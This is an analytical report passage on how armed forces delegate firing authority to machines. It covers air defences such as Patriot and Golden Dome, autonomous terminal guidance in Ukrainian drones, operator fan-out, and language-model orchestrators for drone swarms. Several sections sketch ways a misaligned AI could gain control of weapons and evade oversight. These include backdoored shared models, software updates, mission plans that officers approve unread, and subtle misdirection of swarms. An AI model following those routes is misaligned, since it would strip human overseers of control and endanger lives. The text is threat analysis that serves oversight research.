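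After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each shot. This is good evidence that an armed force can quickly withdraw a machine's standing authority, even during a war. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order left Patriot largely unable to defend against them. By luck, Iraq fired no more of them.

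### When people made the decision

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew were fighting Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned them of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis worked correctly and showed a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew nevertheless reported a descending military aircraft, and people made the decision to fire.

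*Machine Failing* complicates this account by counting the Vincennes among the accidents in which choices about software development were central. Software can hold the right data and still present it in a way that people under fire will misread. Even so, the case undermines the assumption that a human decision is a safe alternative to an automatic one. It also suggests that supervision is a limited defence against misaligned AI. If trained sailors could misread an accurate display, officers under similar stress might well fail to notice a misleading recommendation from software that had been reliable for months.

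### How far the precedent goes

People who expect armed forces to delegate more can point out that air and missile defences have had standing permission to kill for decades. Armed forces kept that permission in place after fatal accidents, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts many of these defences from its senior review. Sceptics can answer that armed forces have limited the permission to fixed areas, narrow types of target and short periods of danger.

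The limit on area has held up well. A Phalanx protects the ship it sits on, and a Patriot battery covers the surrounding sky. The limit on targets is weaker than it sounds, because a weapon can destroy things it has no permission to attack. The interceptor that hit the F-18 was cleared to hit only a ballistic missile, but it could also destroy an aircraft. The limit on time is the least secure of the three, because the Army made automatic mode Patriot's default.

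Other features probably did more to keep these systems from becoming a route to takeover. Their software follows fixed rules and does not make plans. Each ship or battery fights largely on its own, and in 2003 an authority outside the system could cancel its permission to fire. That correction also depended on accidents that everybody could see. A misaligned system that behaved well while it waited for an opportunity would cause no such accidents to prompt the Air Force to act.

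Hawley's experience also suggests that everyday human supervision is weak. American rules have long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined it, and he found that officials would claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing happens, and practice at this doesn't prepare them for the rare minute when they must step in. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

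### Golden Dome

The United States plans to link many separate defences into Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole country. It would connect existing systems such as Patriot and Aegis with new sensors and with interceptors in orbit. The first large tests concentrated on command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Nine companies are helping to develop the command network.

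Several people around Golden Dome want machines to make the decisions. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, says its command system must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US–Canadian air defence command, wants to replace isolated systems that depend on human-speed decisions (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*). A contractor's AI director, who has an obvious interest in selling such systems, told Defense One (2025) that people could move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which would cut a firing team from a dozen to two.

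General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told a conference in August 2026 that he wants a more flexible approach, in which operators can select how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. A human could approve everything in peacetime, and operators would increase the automation as an attack speeds up.

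Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and write from inside the industry, but they point out that nobody has said who decides how much authority to fire the system gets. An interceptor in orbit can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning and only if the orbit passes within range. In a large attack, software would have to match hundreds of launches to interceptors within seconds and decide which to leave for later defences. Somebody therefore has to write the rules beforehand, including what the system should do if an apparent launch might be debris, or if an enemy has learned how to make operators give the system more authority. Gopalaswamy and Dant looked through the contract awards and found that the government had been buying sensors and interceptors, but they found no such rules yet and no test of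 them.

Golden Dome would go beyond the older defences in two of the properties that make a grant of authority dangerous. It would cover a continent, and one command system would choose which weapon to use against each threat across many units, like a swarm controller on a very large scale. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the software could migrate to American forces overseas. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *State of the Union Golden Dome* reports that General Gregory Guillot, who commands the forces that defend North America, has said Golden Dome's command and control would be useful in other regions.

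The system would still have no authority to choose missions, and interceptors are poor weapons for seizing territory, but they could help defend it. A command system that controlled Patriot batteries near a data centre could shoot down aircraft sent to attack the centre. It could also hold fire and let an enemy's missiles through. The Air Force switched off a few batteries in Iraq, but a government would find it much harder to switch off defences it relied on, especially during a crisis.

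All of this depends on money that Congress has not approved. DefenseScoop reported in August that further tests needed fiscal year 2027 funding, most of which depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill. Golden Dome's projected cost was $180 billion, and some independent estimates exceeded a trillion. The Space Force plans to demonstrate its first interceptors in orbit in 2028, so for now Golden Dome is better evidence of what officials want than of the authority they have delegated.

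### The counter-drone rules of 2026

Defence against small drones is also changing, though so far the change concerns human permission. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as an attempt to speed up approvals for buying and fielding these weapons, and mentions no permission for them to fire automatically.

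The frustration behind it is understandable. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023, and nobody there had the authority to act. Too much reluctance to shoot can also kill people, as firing too readily did in 2003. A month after the Langley flights, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor.

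But the memo changes the incentives for the people who decide on requests. An official who refuses one now leaves a record of the risk he took, and Vincent describes no similar requirement for approvals. If the same rule ever applied to requests for automatic firing, it would push officers towards granting them.

### Is there a role for a general-purpose model?

Older defences such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot don't need AI. They act on conditions that people set in advance, and Patriot's automatic logic dates from the 1970s. Golden Dome is harder to judge. Guetlein says it uses AI mainly to combine data from many sensors, and that it will also need AI to choose an interceptor for each threat and close the fire-control loop, but he did not say what kind of AI.

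A frontier model would be an odd choice for fire control. Matching interceptors to missiles is a well-defined mathematical problem, and specialised software can solve it faster and more predictably than a large language model. A frontier model is more likely to advise officers on what an enemy intends or draft the rules that the faster software follows. The Space Review has compared Golden Dome with the Pentagon's existing target-finding software, which can already recommend weapons to use. If officers came to rely on similar advice about when to increase automation, the model giving it would have considerable effective authority over the defences, even without permission to fire.

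## Has jamming in Ukraine taken humans out of drone attacks?

So far, jamming in Ukraine has mostly removed pilots from the last seconds of a drone attack, after they have chosen the target. In a few reported cases software also chose what to hit, but much about those cases remains unconfirmed. Armed forces have a reason to let software finish an attack because the radio link to the pilot often fails before the drone reaches its target. Air defences fire by themselves for a different reason, mainly that missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The pressure created by failing radio links is probably the best current evidence for the view that combat will push humans out of the decision.

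### How jamming stops a drone

The typical small attack drone in this war is a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another carries the video back. Many drones also use satellite navigation, such as GPS.

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that these links use. A receiver can pick out a signal only if it is strong enough compared with the noise, and the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A jammer beside the target therefore has a large advantage over a pilot several kilometres away. Suppose the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 250 metres from it. If their aerials are alike and nothing stands in the way, the jammer can match the pilot's signal with 1/400 of his transmitter's power:

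(250 / 5,000)² = 1/400

A jammer far from the pilot has more trouble blocking the drone's video, because its noise has to drown out the video signal at the pilot's receiver. But a pilot who loses either the video or the control link can no longer steer properly. Satellite navigation signals are so faint when they reach the drone that even a weak jammer can block them. An enemy can also send fake signals that make the drone miscalculate its position.

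*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two Russian jamming methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres by stopping drones on their final approach. Larger jammers with their own generators disrupt much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming, and a delay of two or three seconds on the link may make a pilot miss a fast vehicle.

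### How terminal guidance works

Engineers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a drone to its target in the last part of its flight without an operator. CSIS describes how pilots use the VGI-9, one of the most common Ukrainian systems. Before each mission, somebody enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function, so the enemy can't use it on a captured drone. The pilot flies the drone to the target area while watching a display of signal strength relative to noise. If jamming becomes severe, he can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. He then looks for a target and locks on to it, and the onboard computer flies the rest of the way. If the link still works, he can nudge the drone towards a weak point, such as thin armour.

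Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a small camera and computer that fit on an ordinary FPV drone. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target on his screen. One algorithm then tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The drone flies alone only briefly. CSIS reports that software could recognise a target from about 1 kilometre away in combat, and from 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 1 kilometre in 36 seconds. For about the last 11 seconds, it is within 300 metres of the target, where a portable jammer would work. The pilot can no longer abort the attack, but he has already chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers describe their Tyuvik drone in much the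 same way, saying it can strike by itself once an operator has determined the target.

Terminal guidance only carries out a pilot's decision, but software that searches for targets has engagement authority. Nobody has picked a particular target when the drone takes off, so the software has to find objects, classify them and select one to attack.

The step from terminal guidance to engagement authority may be technically small. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it plans to add automatic bomb release, then automatic target recognition, then navigation without GPS, and finally automatic take-off and landing. It hopes that pilots will eventually need only to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. If these plans succeed, an army that had bought the drones for terminal guidance could later give them engagement authority without replacing most of the hardware.

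### How much terminal guidance helps

The most quoted figures come from a March 2025 CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study calls this a three- or fourfold improvement, but the ranges are consistent with anything from a 3.5-fold to an eightfold increase.

The numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, several of which agreed on them. No test compared the same pilots attacking the same targets with and without the software. The companies want to sell it, and the soldiers may remember successful flights better than failed ones. Some gain is plausible because the software addresses a known cause of failure, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

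The benefit also depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions mostly succeeded 10–15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots managed 30–50%. Terminal guidance might therefore double a skilled pilot's success rate and increase a beginner's fivefold. CSIS also found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The features therefore let armies use people with little training, which may prove at least as important as the resistance to jamming.

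Dmytro, a Ukrainian drone soldier, was less enthusiastic. *Why Ukraine’s AI Drones Aren’t a Breakthrough Yet* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I’d rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI". His preference could be sensible even if CSIS is right, because it depends on the pilot. On CSIS's numbers, three ordinary drones with a 15% success rate would average 0.45 hits, and one guided drone with a 75% rate would average 0.75. But a good pilot who hit 40% of the time would average 1.2 hits with the three ordinary drones. Dmytro also complained that chips and cameras added a lot to the price, although The Fourth Law put its module at only $50 to $100.

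The software had trouble in hills and forests, and with moving targets. In CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a man involved in developing such drones says the algorithms can be confused by trees and sometimes mistake glinting puddles for vehicles. Operators therefore had to double-check each lock, which nobody can do when a drone selects its own targets after losing its link.

### How many drones have it

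In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. *Drone Wars*, from the British politician Tom Tugendhat's newsletter The Reset, reports that half of all the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 "are intended to have some form of AI guidance". Those drones may not all have been delivered with it, and "some form" could cover anything from holding a steady course to choosing a target.

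Nobody appears to have published a measured share of drones with terminal guidance for 2026, but the total number of drones is easier to establish. Ihor Fedirko, who heads a Ukrainian arms industry council, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль* that the armed forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. A serving soldier and former member of parliament expects production of 8 to 9 million this year, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*. If only one in twenty of those had terminal guidance, that would be 400,000 to 450,000 drones. Terminal guidance could therefore be rare in any one unit and still be common across the war.

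### Keeping the pilot with a cable

Militaries can get around jamming without making drones autonomous. By mid-2024 Russia was using drones that unwind a spool of optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact.

Ukraine followed, and fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those its National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%*. The mix may differ in other services. But in *Pace of drone supplies to Ukraine’s Armed Forces has increased significantly*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described growing supplies of fibre-optic drones across the armed forces. CEPA found that fibre-optic drones dominated the battlefield while commanders waited for better AI.

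The sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence. Under some of the heaviest jamming any army has faced, many units chose a cheap fibre-optic link that kept a human in the loop over software that removed one. They seem to have chosen it because it worked better, so they might switch if the software improved. Fibre's limits could also eventually favour software, since each drone still needs its own pilot, which matters if pilots are scarce, and cannot fly farther than its cable.

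CSIS found that the final approach of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has attacked oil refineries deep inside Russia, was still mainly manual, even against a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Long-range attacks like these are therefore still partly flown by hand, although they are where one would most expect the pilot to have disappeared. The Lyutyi has to cross a 60-kilometre belt of jammers along the border, and Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operator stays in contact with it. Some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate without GPS by comparing the view from their camera with stored satellite images.

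### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the claim to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. That figure is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

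According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front with an autonomous "Terminator mode" switched on. The operators had no connection to the drones and saw no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

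Nobody watched the attacks, and the second group of pilots inferred the deaths from what they saw afterwards. They could be right, but soldiers near Chasiv Yar were also under fire from other weapons, and nobody has published footage or a log linking the bodies to these drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, which took place around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and its rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

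Kokhanovskyy has a stake in those rules. According to an earlier piece in Small Wars Journal, he wants them changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now need a human only at the last step. His stake is a reason to want a second source, though his story may still be true, and he takes some risk by admitting to a test that breaks official policy.

In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, Ukrainian flight instructor Roman Svitan describes a somewhat different arrangement, in which software called "Terminator" takes over when a drone loses its link, well beyond the point from which it could fly home. He argues that this protects Ukrainian troops, but it would not protect a civilian or a wounded soldier in the same area.

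The difference affects who decides to delegate. In Kokhanovskyy's test, Ukrainian forces deliberately gave the drones engagement authority before launch. If Svitan is right about how the software normally works, a Russian jammer could trigger the handover, leaving the software to choose a target the pilot had meant to choose himself. A drone's behavior after it loses contact is therefore an important part of what its owners have permitted.

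These drones were a tiny part of the war by any account. Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). That count might miss attacks of this kind, since a drone that sends no video can't confirm its own hit. But Ukraine awards units points for confirmed hits, which they can spend on equipment. A unit that sent out drones without a video feed would have to film the results some other way to earn points, so it has a practical reason to keep a pilot watching.

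The Kargu-2 drones in Libya were also called a "first" in 2021, but it was never clear that they had killed anyone, as Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) pointed out.

### The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings. Ukrainian investigators say the drone, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the stored images of the terrain and the code listing the objects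 the drone would recognise and attack.

The code is the most important evidence because it lists target types, which suggests that the drone was searching for something to hit. A drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna could otherwise have been only following stored images to a fixed point, as some long-range drones do.

Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left only the final aim point to software that could recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* recounts that before reaching the tanks, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Three people died because Russian forces attacked a petrol station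 with a drone that couldn't get round a building and that nobody could call off, not because the software selected them.

The evidence is incomplete. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were Jetson Orins. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of its code comes from Ukrainian investigators, who work for one side in the war. Similar wreckage from before July makes their account more credible. It is reasonable to believe that Russia is testing drones that choose their own aim points, but it is less certain whether this one did.

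The Molniya may not be the first. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found no parts that would let an operator control it, and groups of V2Us seemed to coordinate by recognising markings painted on one another. Yet CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande two months later, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. It also says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These two claims are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means choosing a target without an operator, while "end-to-end" autonomy also includes planning the whole mission from a goal.

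Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Fedorov, by then out of office, told the New York Times that Ukraine had been testing its own target-selecting system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the armed forces are already testing what the rules forbid, the rules may change to allow it, much as Patriot's emergency mode became its normal one.

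### A drone nobody can reach

To steer a radio-controlled drone, a misaligned AI in a data centre would need the same link as a human pilot, and the same jammers would stop it. Neither the AI nor the pilot could reach a drone that had lost its link or never had an antenna. Some steps towards autonomous weapons therefore do not bring a hostile AI closer to commanding them.

The drone's own software is also an unlikely source of hostile plans. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips, and these models only recognise objects or fly the aircraft. A hostile AI system would therefore have to influence the drones before launch, through shared software, an update or the choice of mission.

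Shared software would let an AI attempting a takeover affect many drones, but it would have little control over them. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were working on AI guidance in 2025, so a fault in one company's module would leave most drones unaffected. Their products may be less varied than that number suggests, because Ukraine has retrained publicly available AI models for its drones (Breaking Defense, 2025), and a hidden flaw in a popular model could spread to many products. The flaw would still have to make drones attack the right targets at a useful time without an outside signal, perhaps by responding to a date or a painted mark. Even then, most of the drones would be packed in boxes or flying over enemy lines.

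An update could do more, because it can change a weapon's abilities after an army has tested and approved it. Gerald Mako warns in the 2026 Small Wars Journal article that military institutions set rules for equipment when they buy it and are poorly prepared for software that expands its abilities a week later. An AI system that helped write updates might turn terminal guidance into target selection across thousands of drones without any officer deciding to delegate that choice. Encryption could make this harder to notice. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, but the army may then need the company's help to check what it has installed.

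Some future weapons might keep learning in combat, and so change without an update. Ayeza Areej, in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, worries that an earlier test would no longer show how such weapons will behave. She accepts that neither the ten quadcopters nor the Zaporizhzhia drone learned in this way. Separate learning might even protect against a takeover, since drones that learned from different battles would come to behave differently and be less likely to share a fault. That protection would disappear if their owner pooled the data and sent one retrained model back to all of them.

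The choice of mission is the most serious of these routes. A drone that will lose contact has to carry instructions for where to go and what to look for. For a Lyutyi attack, analysts prepare a plan of 15 to 20 pages, and the flight path of such a long-range drone usually has more than 1,000 points. If software wrote those plans and officers approved them unread, a hostile system could misdirect the drones without ever contacting them in flight. The lost link would then help the hostile system, because people who discovered the mistake could not call the drones back. Jamming would stop a hostile AI from steering drones by radio, but it would be much less useful against drones that already carry its instructions.

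Bondar and Mande think the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, and they want the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both. Their main example is Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield system that began as a digital map and now combines information from many sensors, keeps drones out of one another's way and helps identify friendly forces. They expect such software to eventually make decisions across the whole kill chain, but they do not show that Delta already assigns missions without human approval.

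Jamming could still encourage armies to give such software more authority. When pilots can't correct a mission after launch, planners have to decide more of it beforehand. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so its planners will probably want software to do much of the planning.

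## Will a shortage of operators leave many weapons to one person or none?

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming, but each needs its own pilot, so the number of pilots limits how many an army can fly at once. The United States is now ordering attack drones by the ten thousand, and the Pentagon is paying companies for software that would let one person direct a whole fleet. If people can't manage that many weapons, software will have to do some of the work. Whether this gives the software real authority depends on which tasks it does.

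### How many drones, and how many people?

The first big American plan was Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that only hundreds had reached the field by then. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports a more positive account from the programme's former director, who said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands on contract. The two accounts are compatible, since drones on contract may not yet have been delivered. The Congressional Research Service also lists, among the issues for Congress, how many people the armed forces would need to operate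 thousands of such systems.

Drone Dominance, which began in late 2025, is much bigger. The Pentagon holds contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly each company's drones, and orders from the winners. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the first contest led to orders for about 30,000 one-way attack drones and that the second should lead to about 60,000 more. The target is more than 200,000 by 2027. Officials want to cut the price per drone from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since asked for roughly $50 billion to move towards hundreds of thousands of autonomous systems and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov.

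Deliveries have been slower. In June, Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) counted only 20,000 drones on order, and just one company had finished its share of 2,400. In August, Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reported that a lack of parts had since held up other winners. So far the United States has probably had a greater shortage of drones than of people to fly them.

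An army could use 200,000 one-way drones with far fewer pilots, because each drone occupies its pilot only until it hits something. If each pilot launched ten a day, 2,000 pilots would use up the whole stock in ten days. The drone that won the first Gauntlet used a fibre-optic cable, and its operators had trained for two hours on each system. An army could fight this way for months, with one person controlling each drone in the air. It would run short of pilots when thousands of drones had to fly at once, for example to overwhelm a fleet's defences before the fleet could land troops.

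Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly beside American fighters. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, gave a planning figure of 1,000 of them, two for each of 500 fighters. Even with only two jets to direct, the pilot may have just a few seconds for each, because she is also flying a fighter, possibly under fire. She can therefore give each jet only brief orders and must leave it to work out the rest.

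On 30 September 2026 Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for all these machines under a four-star officer, and set up a team called Project Agincourt to build it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, though creating it requires legislation. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to "deliver persistent combat power". The mission does not specify who may fire, so despite its name the command could carry it out in full with a human approving every attack.

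### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can handle. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe the standard estimate, which needs two quantities. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. While one vehicle looks after itself, she can attend to *NT/IT* others, and adding the first one gives:

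N = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can operate alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can handle 120/20 + 1 = 7 drones.

This estimate assumes a perfect operator who turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Real drones have to wait, because she is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem yet. If *WT* is the waiting time added to each turn, the formula becomes:

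N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Twenty seconds of waiting reduces the number of drones our operator can control to 120/40 + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tested the effect with a simulation of identical drones working independently. Waiting cut the predicted number by up to 67%, and most of the delay arose because operators had lost track of the situation. A 67% cut would leave our operator with about two of her seven drones.

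Experiments give figures of the same order. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 with robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 with robots that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites earlier work in which Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns after about eight simulated robots. Taranta and colleagues cite a range of eight to twelve. These numbers vary with the task, and none of them is a fixed limit on how many robots a person can control.

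An army that wants each operator to control more drones can make the drones more independent or make orders quicker to give. In the first example, either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the number of drones per operator from 7 to 13. Both changes leave more of the detail to software.

Checking a target takes interaction time too. If an officer takes 15 seconds to check each of 100 proposed attacks, he needs 25 minutes without pausing. Even the Israeli officer who described Lavender took slightly longer than 15 seconds on each target. A careful review might take several minutes per target, and some targets would have moved before the officer reviewed them.

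### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can direct many more than a dozen vehicles comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In November 2021 teams brought swarms of small drones and ground robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Two trained commanders worked in separate shifts, each wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. They loaded plans prepared before the mission or ordered "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, rather than steering the vehicles. Software then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras or equipment, the vehicles found their own routes, and a fresh drone could replace one whose battery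 was low. An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from measurements such as their speech and movement. It rated them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates.

Taranta and colleagues report that, at the same exercise, a system from the defence company Northrop Grumman let one user control 174 vehicles. An earlier project had needed two people for fifty drones. But the user had help from a commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who watched the network and dealt with faulty vehicles, and others who recovered the machines and prepared them to go out again. The ratio of 174 to one includes only the user, and an army would also have to find the rest of the team.

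The exercises also left out the hardest part of an attack, which is deciding whether, for example, a man carrying a long object is a soldier. The people and objects in the town were mostly printed tags similar to QR codes. A vehicle that read a tag looked up whether it stood for an enemy or a civilian and, if it was an enemy, "neutralised" it by Bluetooth. The workload estimates measure how strained the commanders were, not how often they would have caught a wrong target, and they come from two people who knew the system well. Adams and colleagues have good evidence that one person can move a hundred robots around a town, but supervising a hundred attacks would be much harder.

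An order at this level can include permission to attack that the operator hasn't thought much about. Taranta and colleagues describe a vehicle that is moving to a new position when other software on board detects a threat the vehicle can't escape, interrupts the move and engages the threat. If the vehicle were armed and its owners had enabled that behaviour, an operator who ordered only a move would also have sent out something that could start a fight.

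### Giving orders in plain language

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet. One sponsor was the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator. The group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted people to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they had in mind without clicking through menus. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

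Almost as soon as the contest began, two companies that work with OpenAI included one of its language models in their bids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). People familiar with the plan said the model would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or choosing targets. A diagram in one bid showed the model in a box marked "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines.

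Other entrants may go further. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI were working together on the entire project, and that later phases were to include finding and engaging targets. Some defence officials were uneasy about this and wanted generative AI limited to translation.

A short order leaves a lot for the translation software to fill in. Suppose a commander says, "Stop anyone crossing the river tonight." The software has to decide which stretch of river she means, how many drones to send, and whether "stop" means warn or kill. It could show her its plan and wait for her to confirm it, which would keep the decision with her if she read the plan. But reading it takes time, and plain language was meant to save time. If she routinely confirms plans without reading them, much of the effective authority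 passes to the software.

A misaligned model in that position would have access to every vehicle under it, even if it were authorized only to translate orders. It could send eight drones on a patrol that needed six, or station them slightly away from where the commander wanted them. For now the danger looks small. A person familiar with OpenAI's role said the company would supply an open-source model, not its most advanced one, and a weaker model is less likely to be able to plan and hide such a scheme. An investigator could also compare the commander's recorded words with what the drones did.

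Nobody outside the programme can yet tell how well the software works. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a statement of 19 November that the programme had advanced, but the Pentagon will publish the results only when the challenge ends. A high ratio of vehicles to people would mean little unless the results also show how often the software misunderstood an order and whether the operator noticed.

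The leaders of Project Agincourt want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose their own mixes of drones, according to MeriTalk. But the orchestrator is supposed to work with any make of vehicle, so using different drones would give little protection if one model passed on the orders to all of them.

### What can an army do when it has too few operators?

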